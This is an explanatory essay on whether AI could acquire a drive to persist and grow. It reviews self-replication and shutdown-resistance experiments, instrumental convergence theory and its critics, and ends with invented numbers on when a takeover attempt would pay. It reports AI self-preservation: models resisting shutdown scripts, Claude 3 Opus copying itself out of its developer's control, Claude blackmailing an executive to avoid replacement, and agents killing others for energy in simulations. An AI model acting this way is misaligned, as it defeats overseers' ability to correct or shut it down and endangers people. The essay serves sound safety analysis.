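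Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models have survival instincts, probably learned from human writing. They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when the task was described as a "game" because its earlier attacks reflected a real instinct. But the model may instead have been acting out whatever kind of story the instructions seemed to describe. The instructions also mentioned that agents could kill others for energy, which made violence an obvious option. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the larger ones, never attacked when resources were scarce.

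Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami makes a fixed survival instinct seem less likely. They told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, nearly all models complied every time. When it crossed poison that would soon kill them, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These agents may have avoided the poison to preserve themselves, or because they predicted that they would die before reaching the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for a task even though it had killed to survive in half of the scarcity trials.

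### Copying themselves to other machines

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to self-replicate from the inclination to do it. A model has the ability if it succeeds when it tries, and the inclination if it seeks to copy itself. The best evidence of the inclination is a model trying to copy itself without being asked.

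AI models' ability to copy themselves has improved quickly. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, measured the necessary skills separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the models in the institute's tests as good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at other tasks. Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University reported in 2025 that a model could copy itself to a machine it could already access. In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research found that, when instructed, models could install working copies of an AI system on a series of test machines, and that newer models succeeded far more often than those from a year earlier.

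These tests were easier than the real world. The machines lacked ordinary defences, the researchers told the models which machine to target, and few computers on the internet have the hardware to run a large model. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such systems than about AI spreading on its own. Although models have become better at copying themselves, companies have given this ability less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that does not delay a model's release.

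There is much less evidence that AI agents are inclined to copy themselves than that they can do so when instructed. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as success rates on instructed tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

AI models have tried to copy themselves without being instructed to, in situations that researchers designed to provoke such attempts. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that some models tried to copy themselves to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In 2025 Boxuan Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under pressure from their working conditions. In another 2024 study, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain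 it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy itself out of the developer's control in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

In such cases, copying may have been only a means to another goal. Claude 3 Opus, for example, may have wanted to keep refusing harmful requests. An AI with the growth drive would need no threat or task to start copying itself, and would have no reason to stop once a threat had passed.

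Air and colleagues expect training on longer tasks to make self-preservation a more common instrumental goal.

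## The instrumental convergence argument, and what changes when growth is the final goal

The expectation that longer tasks will make AI agents protect themselves comes from an older argument. According to that argument, a capable enough agent given an ordinary, seemingly harmless task would seek survival and resources in order to do it, even if it had no drive to grow to begin with.

### From chess to survival

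The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful. In his view, advanced systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's main example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. It can't win any after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. He writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this step to friends. More computing power would help the robot find better moves, and more money would buy chess books and lessons. In a talk on the original paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said the robot would also try to break into other machines and copy itself.

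In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains how survival leads to growth. Damage usually happens in one place, so a robot that cares only about chess is safer with copies of itself in many places. Each copy would still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'. If someone else held resources the robot needed, it might get them by trade, manipulation, theft or murder. The robot could therefore end up doing much of what an AI with the growth drive would do.

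In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and usual form. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise their chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can have good reasons to do something, such as filling in their tax returns, without a drive to do it. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI benevolent.

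Bostrom thought an AI could want very large amounts of resources even if its goal was local. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use material from other stars to build defences around it. But he allowed that expansion might not be worthwhile for an AI that could not easily gather resources or that faced equally powerful rivals.

*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a reason why a superintelligent AI might act against people before it was fully ready. People who had built one such AI might build another, which could take a share of the universe's resources or destroy the first. The first AI couldn't control when this happened, so it would prefer plans that worked quickly and depended little on anyone else's decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to indifference,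 not malice. They mention in passing that an AI might want to become larger for its own sake, which is close to the growth drive, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

An argument that an AI would take resources has to show that taking them is better than its other options, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get you there, but so would a $400 one. Most goals probably benefit from more resources of some kind, but it is harder to show that the best way to get them involves taking them from people.

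### When an indifferent agent takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, used a mathematical model to study when an agent would leave people alone. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's final score is

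U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. Suppose people live in region h. The agent is indifferent to that region if Uₕ is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that may need resources to start but has no lasting cost and produces something new. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually repay the energy that went into making them. The proof then has three steps:

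1. Suppose one of the agent's best plans leaves region h alone, but the agent has enough spare resources to start a cheap lunch there. Adding the cheap lunch can't lower its score, because it gets its resources back and doesn't care about h. So at least one equally good plan takes resources from h.
2. Suppose also that the resources from h would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Every plan that leaves h alone then scores less than one that doesn't, so all the best plans take something from h.
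3. If the agent cares about h a little, the second result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in h.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and provides one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but only outside region h. Suppose region h has four bits and the only other region has four 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it must burn two of the 0s to change the other two, so it scores 2. If it burns the four bits in h, it can change all four 0s and score 4.

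If the agent also gets a bonus of 1 for leaving h untouched, it would still burn h, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. With a bonus of 3, it would leave h alone. But the agent has to value h being left untouched. If it instead wanted 1s in h as well, it would rewrite or burn nearly every bit there, whatever the inhabitants preferred.

In the model, the agent doesn't spare region h just because it could find richer resources elsewhere, such as in space. It leaves h alone only if taking the resources there would use up more than it gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely on Earth, where a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They also expect the agent to trade with people only while it gains more from trade than from force.

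The second step guarantees only that the agent takes something from region h, and that could be a small amount. The toy agent takes nearly everything because it has a use for every bit. In the model, people can fight back only by making the agent's actions use more resources, and the result doesn't cover a war that would destroy more than it gained. The result therefore applies best to an AI that is already much stronger than people, and it doesn't show whether an AI would reach that position.

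### Why most goals favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what we could predict about an agent's behavior if we knew its options but not its goal. They studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and gets a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

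Suppose a robot can accept shutdown and stay off forever, or stay on and spend the rest of time either sorting parcels or weeding a garden. The robot cares about its average reward in the long run, and the three final states have different rewards, so there are six ways to rank them.

| Highest reward | Second | Lowest reward | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Parcels | Garden | Accept shutdown |
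| Off | Garden | Parcels | Accept shutdown |
| Parcels | Off | Garden | Stay on |
| Parcels | Garden | Off | Stay on |
| Garden | Off | Parcels | Stay on |
| Garden | Parcels | Off | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six rankings. If the robot could choose among nine activities instead of two, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the rankings.

The proof is to swap Off with Parcels in every ranking that has Off at the top. Each new ranking has Parcels at the top, so it favours staying on. Different rankings remain different after the swap, so at least as many rankings favour staying on as favour shutdown. The garden adds further rankings that favour staying on, so those rankings are the majority.

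Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning those rewards to different states. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of another action's options. Under certain conditions, the first action is then optimal for at least as many of these assignments as the second. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

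They define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most total reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the weight it gives each step compared with the one before. E is the average over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off, 2/3 if it stays on with two activities to choose from, and 9/10 if it stays on with nine.

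The theorem supports the argument's claim about survival better than its claim about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources in ways that leave less for others. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner speculates that such agents would seek nearly all available resources, but acknowledges that nobody yet has a formal account of when seeking power takes power away from other agents. The results also concern agents that always make the best possible choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work by Krakovna and Kramar that extends the conclusion about shutdown to goals an agent learns in training, although Turner has warned against treating trained systems as if they maximised reward.

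### Wanting growth for its own sake

With the growth drive, we already know what the AI wants, so we don't need to count possible goals. In the robot's position, an AI with this drive would always rank Off last, which only two of the six rankings in the table do. A robot that ranked Parcels first, Off second and Garden last would stay on to sort parcels, but would accept shutdown if someone closed the parcel depot. People couldn't get an AI with the growth drive to prefer shutdown by taking away its other options.

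Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second step becomes simpler too. They must assume that the resources in region h would help the agent achieve something elsewhere. If the AI's score is the amount of resources it controls, taking those resources raises the score directly. If the score is the number of its running copies, the AI isn't indifferent to region h, because copies could run there.

Making persistence and growth the AI's only goals also removes other values that might restrain it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI with an ordinary task might also care about these things, and might even seek power in order to help people, whereas an AI that cares only about its own persistence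 and growth would do neither.

An agent with a task might stop seeking resources once it had finished, but an AI that wants to grow without limit can never finish. According to Arbital, an agent with a limited goal would probably stop if it also avoids having a large effect on the world.

But limiting the AI's goal may not be enough to protect people. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there were 32. Each check would be less useful than the last, but if checking didn't interfere with anything else the AI wanted, it would have no reason to stop. An AI that wanted exactly a thousand data centres might likewise keep building defences and instruments to make sure it still had a thousand. A limit on growth therefore protects people only if the AI also accepts some level of certainty as enough.

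An AI that only wanted to persist could keep spreading for ever smaller gains in safety. Suppose it keeps copies at several sites, and each site independently has a 10% chance of destruction. The AI's chance of disappearing is 10% with one site, 1% with two, and one in ten billion with ten. An eleventh site would still reduce the risk, though by less than one in ten billion. Arbital similarly argues that an AI that wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible might use up another star for a tiny improvement in its chances.

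In some ways, wanting survival for its own sake makes an AI less flexible. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, if two AIs had the same goal, the weaker one might destroy itself so the stronger one could replace it. A chess robot could accept this because the stronger robot would win more games. An AI with the growth drive would normally refuse, since its replacement's growth would not be its own.

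### What the growth drive leaves open

What the AI counts as itself affects whether it tolerates altered copies and also whether it cooperates with exact ones. Bostrom suggests that software agents, which can move between machines and duplicate themselves exactly, might care less about preserving a particular body or program than about whether their goals continue. This reasoning works for the chess robot, whose goal is about chess, but it is less clear that it applies to an AI whose goal is about itself. Two growth-seeking AIs with identical code might still be rivals, because each would want its own growth. If each counted the other as part of itself, they could cooperate completely.

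What an AI counts as itself also affects how easily people could satisfy it. For an AI that only wanted to persist and counted a stored copy as survival, a few well-protected storage devices might be enough, and it might not mind if people switched off the running version. An AI that counted only running copies would need a constant supply of electricity. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, recommends that if nobody can make reliably safe AIs, people should build ones that can be satisfied with few resources. An AI content with storage would fit that description, provided it also accepted a small risk of loss.

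What counts as growth is equally unclear. Omohundro notes that a chess robot might keep its number of wins in an internal register. If its goal were to maximize that number, it could change it without playing any chess. An AI that wanted a high count of its copies might similarly raise the count without making any copies. It would need little extra memory to store a larger count, since each added bit doubles the largest number it can store, and a gigabyte could hold a number with more than two billion digits. Such an AI might still take resources to protect the register.

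If the goal refers to real hardware or running copies, the AI couldn't achieve it by changing a number. A goal of controlling the largest possible share of the world's computers might be worse than a goal of controlling as many as possible, because the AI could increase its share by destroying other people's computers.

The AI's two final goals can also conflict. Suppose it could double its size by taking a 10% risk of destruction. It would refuse if it cared only about survival, but accept if it wanted the largest possible expected size, because a 90% chance of doubling gives an expected size of 1.8 times the original. After ten such gambles, its expected size would be about 357 times the original, but it would have only a 35% chance of still existing. After 50, its chance of survival would be about 0.5%. We can't tell from the description "wants to persist and grow" how the AI would balance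 these goals.

Gallow finds in *Instrumental Convergence?* that even agents with randomly selected desires tend to favour choices that leave less to chance. This could give an AI with the growth drive a reason either to stay small or to take control of everything that might threaten it, depending on whether it thought war or coexistence was riskier.

### Two routes to harm

The competition models and the instrumental convergence argument describe different ways an AI could harm people. In the competition models, a population does harm by using what people need, and it doesn't have to plan. European grasses displaced California's native plants without planning to. The instrumental convergence argument requires an agent that can predict the results of its actions, but the agent doesn't have to reproduce. Omohundro's chess robot could attack the person about to unplug it without making copies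 of itself.

Competition for resources and deliberate action against people could each happen without the other. Suppose simple machines copied themselves across the world's farmland with no more foresight than the Morris worm. They could cause a famine, but they wouldn't hide, bargain or prepare for a counterattack, so people would have a good chance of finding a weakness. Suppose instead that an AI wanted only to survive and ran on one small server. It would use so little electricity that the competition equations would predict coexistence. But if it could plan well, it might decide that people were the greatest threat to its existence and try to disable them.

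The two routes can also reinforce each other. An AI that planned could lower its own R* or take over people's refuges, which the competition models treat as fixed. Growth would give it more hardware to run its plans on and less to lose in a fight. As it grew, people would have more reason to try to shut it down, which would give it more reason to act against them.

An AI that plans might also limit its own growth, for example by staying off farmland so that people don't cut off its power. But selection among its copies could gradually remove that restraint.

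An objection to one route may not affect the other. If AI systems did not pursue goals consistently, theorems about optimal agents would be a poor guide to their behaviour, but growing numbers of copies would still use electricity and land. If AI and people needed almost entirely different resources, competition would do little harm, but an AI could still see people as a threat.

The precautions differ too. A limit on AI's electricity use would reduce competition, and inspectors could use meters to check large sites. The limit would do much less to stop a capable AI that could cause harm from a single server.

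## Critics of instrumental convergence, and which objections still apply

Several philosophers think the instrumental convergence argument proves much less than its supporters believe. Most of them question whether an AI with an ordinary task would come to seek survival and resources. An AI that seeks only to persist and grow already seeks both, so an objection can be right about ordinary AI without applying to this one.

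### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis that need separate support. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as survival and resources would improve many agents' chances of achieving their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would actually try to get those things. Even Goal Pursuit is too weak to show that AI threatens humanity, because it leaves open how much power the agents would seek. The argument also needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

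People's pursuit of money and power shows how much these claims differ. Most people like to be paid every month, but few would rob a bank, as in Thorstad's earlier example, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people don't try partly because they find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

The example works because people have several goals. An agent might refuse to seek power that would help with one goal because seeking it would interfere with another, so we can't predict its behaviour without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. An AI with only the growth drive has no competing goals. Goal Realization is true of it by definition, and Goal Pursuit very nearly is. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is not true by definition, because an AI that wanted only ten data centres could get them without disempowering anyone.

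Supporters of the argument often reply that developers will give AI the wrong goals by mistake. Thorstad agrees that some mistakes are likely but doubts that they will be large enough. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but wouldn't be dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it would accept human disempowerment to get it. Known mistakes are much smaller and often involve very simple systems. In one game, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves and collected them while ignoring the chests.

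Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand what people mean. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused, explaining that it would be trying to save lives, not cause unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weaker evidence about how an AI would act, since an agent can describe a moral rule without following it. An AI with the growth drive might understand morality well and use that knowledge only to predict what people would do.

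### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, staying on serves most possible goals better than accepting shutdown. Thorstad has three objections to using this theorem as evidence that AI will be catastrophic.

He argues that the theorem addresses the wrong step. Resistance to shutdown matters most when an AI is already doing something terrible, and the theorem doesn't show that it would be. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an AI could seek power in their sense to save whales.

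Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. The robot in the earlier example could accept shutdown, sort parcels or weed a garden. If eight ways of counting sheep replaced shutdown, one of those eight would come first in 80% of the possible rankings.

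If that were a good prediction, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. It seems more likely that a sophisticated agent would see the eight ways of counting sheep as much the same and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what an agent will choose from the number of options, which also weakens the original conclusion about shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is that an AI's values aren't drawn at random. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of swaps that favour crime but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit it. Thorstad expects training to shape an AI's values in a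 similar way, even if imperfectly.

These objections seem right when the theorem is used as a forecast. They don't affect the case against the growth drive, which doesn't rest on counting goals. Dreamland might still appeal to an AI that wanted only to persist, if people could guarantee that it would keep running there. An AI that wanted unlimited growth would accept only if Dreamland kept growing, which would take more and more real hardware.

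### Even odds on survival

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis by assuming almost nothing about what an AI wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Each way the world might turn out, w, gets a number D(w) for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow chooses these numbers at random and independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average, μ. If P_A(w) is the probability that act A leads to w, the expected value of A is

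EU(A) = Σ P_A(w) D(w)

Replacing every D(w) with 2μ − D(w) puts whatever was above average equally far below it. These mirror-image desires are as likely as the originals. They change the expected value of A to 2μ − EU(A), and do the same for every other act, so the better of any two acts becomes the worse. Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either act, even if one would keep it running and the other would lead to its shutdown.

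When Sia has more than two options, some biases appear, including the one already mentioned towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of two others leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and all five outcomes are different. If D follows a normal distribution, Sia chooses the certain outcome about 37% of the time instead of a third. This is because the average of two random numbers tends to be less extreme than a single one, so it is less often the highest. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping the same desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at most weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

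Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the delivery.

Most useful tasks take time, which makes the even odds on survival less reassuring. *The Veto Variable* argues that if a goal requires an AI to keep running for a while, an earlier shutdown makes the goal harder to achieve, however common or rare such goals are. This applies even to the milk example, since Sia has to keep running until it gets back from the shop.

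Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines whether existing accounts can support it. An AI with the growth drive avoids this difficulty with respect to survival, which it wants for its own sake. Its desires also aren't random, since D(w) is higher in worlds where it survives and grows. Gallow's point about the drawbacks of pursuit still matters, although this AI would care about lost time only if the delay reduced its chances of surviving or growing.

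### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Gallow rejects. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including different probabilities of those outcomes. A destroyed agent can only do nothing. If a surviving agent could get the same result as destruction by doing nothing, it can bring about everything a destroyed agent can, and usually more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival.

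Tarsney acknowledges that this idealises the situation. A running machine that does nothing still uses electricity, and people may treat it differently from one that no longer exists. An agent that cared about such differences could prefer its own destruction. In Gallow's model, Sia may care about any difference between worlds, which helps explain why the two philosophers reach different conclusions.

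More resources can be useful to an even wider range of agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can aim for any one of three outcomes and has a 50% chance of getting it, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two. More computing power would raise its chance to 90%. If the AI cares at all which outcome occurs, it will want the computing power. It will also take risks to get it. If its favourite outcome is worth 1 and everything else 0, it would accept up to a 44% chance of losing everything.

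Real choices usually involve giving up one ability to gain another. For example, an AI choosing between control of a port and control of a power station would gain more power over shipping from the port and more power over electricity from the power station. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank all such options without information about the agent's goals. So even if we knew that an AI would seek power, we often couldn't tell what it would do.

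He thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could do everything a less powerful position would allow. It would have no reason to prefer the less powerful position for its own sake, whatever its goals.

Knowing that an AI seeks to grow gives us much of the missing information about its goals. An AI that sought more running copies would usually prefer the power station to the port. Some choices would remain hard to predict, such as one between a small, well-protected site and a large, exposed one. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power weakens the case that such an AI would be harmless, because the AI may come closer to that kind of power as it grows.

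### Would an AI keep the same goal?

Bostrom also expects an AI to protect its goals from change. A chess robot that came to prefer draughts would win fewer games of chess, so while it still cares about chess it seems to have a reason to prevent the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that letting the change happen would not be irrational, because the robot would never fail to take a necessary step towards a goal it had at the time. Once it has given up chess, it no longer wants to win at chess.

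Southan and his colleagues argue only that instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals.

One reader challenged this in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, leaving the wall unfinished on the second day isn't irrational, because she no longer wants it blue. But the reader argues that her decision not to press the button was irrational, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she was preventing it.

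Southan and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They answer that if Marian abandons a goal, she fails to achieve it only after she no longer has it. The reader replies that irrationality consists in not taking the steps a goal requires, whether or not the failure has happened yet. The reader's reply seems stronger, at least if having a goal includes wanting it to be achieved in the future.

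Another reader described the difference in terms of what an agent maximises. Let V_t(s_t) be the value of the state at time t by the agent's goals at that time, and V₀(s_t) its value by the agent's current goals. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(s_t) judges the whole future by its current goals, so it will normally protect them. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V_t(s_t) would, if it could, immediately give itself very easy goals. Southan replied that the paper's argument doesn't depend on any particular formula.

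Ring and Orseau's survival agent has little reason to change its goals, because any change to its code, including its goals, counts as death. An AI with a less strict definition of itself could survive such a change and might have a good reason to make it. If people agreed to keep running only AIs that had no wish to grow, giving up that wish might be the best way to persist. This would be a route to harmlessness, although any copies that kept the wish to grow could later outgrow the ones that gave it up.

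### Switching it off

People who think AI is safe often say that we could just turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers the usual reply that this would be hard to arrange. The challenge is to design an AI that works competently but shuts down on request whenever its actions would cause an existential catastrophe, and that doesn't try to prevent such requests. Thorstad thinks the arguments that this is hard need more evidence and stronger assumptions, though he doesn't claim that it is easy.

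One of those arguments is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six conditions, an agent that expects better results if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to keep people from pressing it. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but prefers to obey when he tells it to drop the thing. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when people ask. An urgent request would also give the AI new evidence that carrying on might lead to disaster.

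Thorstad also rejects the assumption, in Krakovna and Kramar's work on learned goals, that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if the situation is new. Thorstad expects AI to generalise about shutdown requests in much the same way, though he accepts that more training on such requests could help.

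Experiments on current models provide mixed evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to continue in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

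Thorstad notes that this was a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models with clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared when they explained how the models should shut themselves down, and also when they told the models that the purpose was to erase them and install a more capable system. An AI that valued its own persistence should have resisted more after learning this, so the result is good evidence that those models were trying to finish a task rather than survive.

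Another approach is to train an AI not to care how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with agents that collect coins on a small grid. They rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available and for showing no preference between longer and shorter games. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before the game ends, or nine if it presses a button to extend the game. An agent trained this way extends the game half the time, so it collects five coins on average instead of nine. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit, since the longer game could contain any number of coins.

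Such training works directly against a drive to persist, but it might leave a drive to grow intact. An AI could be indifferent to how long it ran and still want as much hardware as possible while it was running. It would let people turn it off, but by then it might already have taken over a great deal of land.

Thorstad's other replies don't apply to an AI that seeks only to persist and grow. The dog in his example obeys because it has some desire to do what he says, and an urgent request about a disaster worries an AI only if the AI cares about the disaster. An AI that cared only about persisting and growing would take the same request as a warning that people were about to turn it off.

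### HAL 9000

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills crew members after learning that they plan to disconnect it. When the surviving astronaut starts removing its memory, it tells him it is afraid. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that people expect real AI to behave like this because, until recently, every goal-directed creature they knew was a product of evolution.

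He points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though it can't win once it is off. Its goal covers only one game, or perhaps one move. He says today's language models are similarly indifferent to shutdown. Developers could keep future AI this way by giving it goals that apply only while it is running and that people can change at any time. They could also set its reward to zero if it resisted.

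Boudry discusses an experiment that seems to contradict him. Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. He still wouldn't give today's AI agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts, because role-play that works just like deception can do real harm.

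Boudry's claim that language models are completely indifferent to shutdown is too strong, given how Schlatter's models behaved before they received clearer instructions. An unfinished task was enough to keep them going, without any fear of death. Boudry knows that the instrumental convergence argument doesn't require emotions, but he disputes whether AI will have goals that are lasting and broad enough to make survival worth protecting. The chess program is a weak guide to this, because companies want agents that can work on long projects without supervision.

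Even if an AI got zero reward for resisting shutdown, it could also avoid shutdown in other ways, such as hiding its mistakes so that nobody wanted to turn it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues therefore proposed that a correctable AI should tolerate being turned off and never manipulate or deceive its programmers.

Boudry still does not support the view that the growth drive is harmless. As in his work with Friederich, he accepts that AI evolving without supervision would be dangerous, and he thinks a ban on self-replicating AI is probably justified. He also warns developers not to program self-preservation into an AI.

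### Sorting the objections

| What the objection puts in doubt | Examples | If an AI already has the growth drive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the drive would arise or last | Gallow's even odds on survival; Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorem; the timing problem; Boudry's essay on HAL; the evolutionary arguments of Drexler and of Boudry and Friederich | No longer applies, unless the AI gives up the drive |
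| Whether an AI would have only this drive | Thorstad's bank robbery; his dog | No longer applies |
| How far an AI would pursue it | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit; Gallow's billionaire; Tarsney's unranked options | Still applies |

Some critics doubt that the growth drive would arise, or that an AI would have no other goals. Like Drexler's argument about where a drive comes from, these doubts make an AI with only the growth drive less likely, but such an AI would be no safer if it did exist.

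The overall risk is the chance that such an AI exists multiplied by the chance that it does serious harm if it exists. If good arguments lowered the first chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the risk would fall by a factor of 100, which would matter a great deal in deciding what to worry about. But the second chance would stay the same, and calling the AI harmless is a claim about that chance.

The second probability could be higher than it first appears. If ordinary development rarely produces a growth drive, the AIs that have one may come mostly from uncontrolled copying or from people who deliberately built them to survive. Uncontrolled copying would tend to favour AIs with few limits on their growth.

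### How far it would go

How much power such an AI would seek remains an open question, because its drive to grow can be weak or strong, limited or unlimited. Even an AI with no concern for people would have to weigh the benefit of more power against the risk to itself of seeking it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI living alongside people has a 99% chance of surviving and growing to ten times its present size. A successful attempt to take over the world would let it grow to 100 times its present size, but people would destroy it if the attempt failed. An AI that wanted to maximize its expected size would try once its chance of success was above about 10%. An AI that wanted only to persist, or to grow tenfold and no further, would wait until its chance was above 99%.

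The gap between 10% and 99% supports Thorstad's view that we can't assume an agent will go to extremes just because power would be useful to it. It also fits Tarsney's view that an agent's goals matter less as it approaches absolute power. If the AI became so strong that a takeover had a 99.9% chance of success, all three versions would attempt it, except any that considered a 99% chance of survival good enough.
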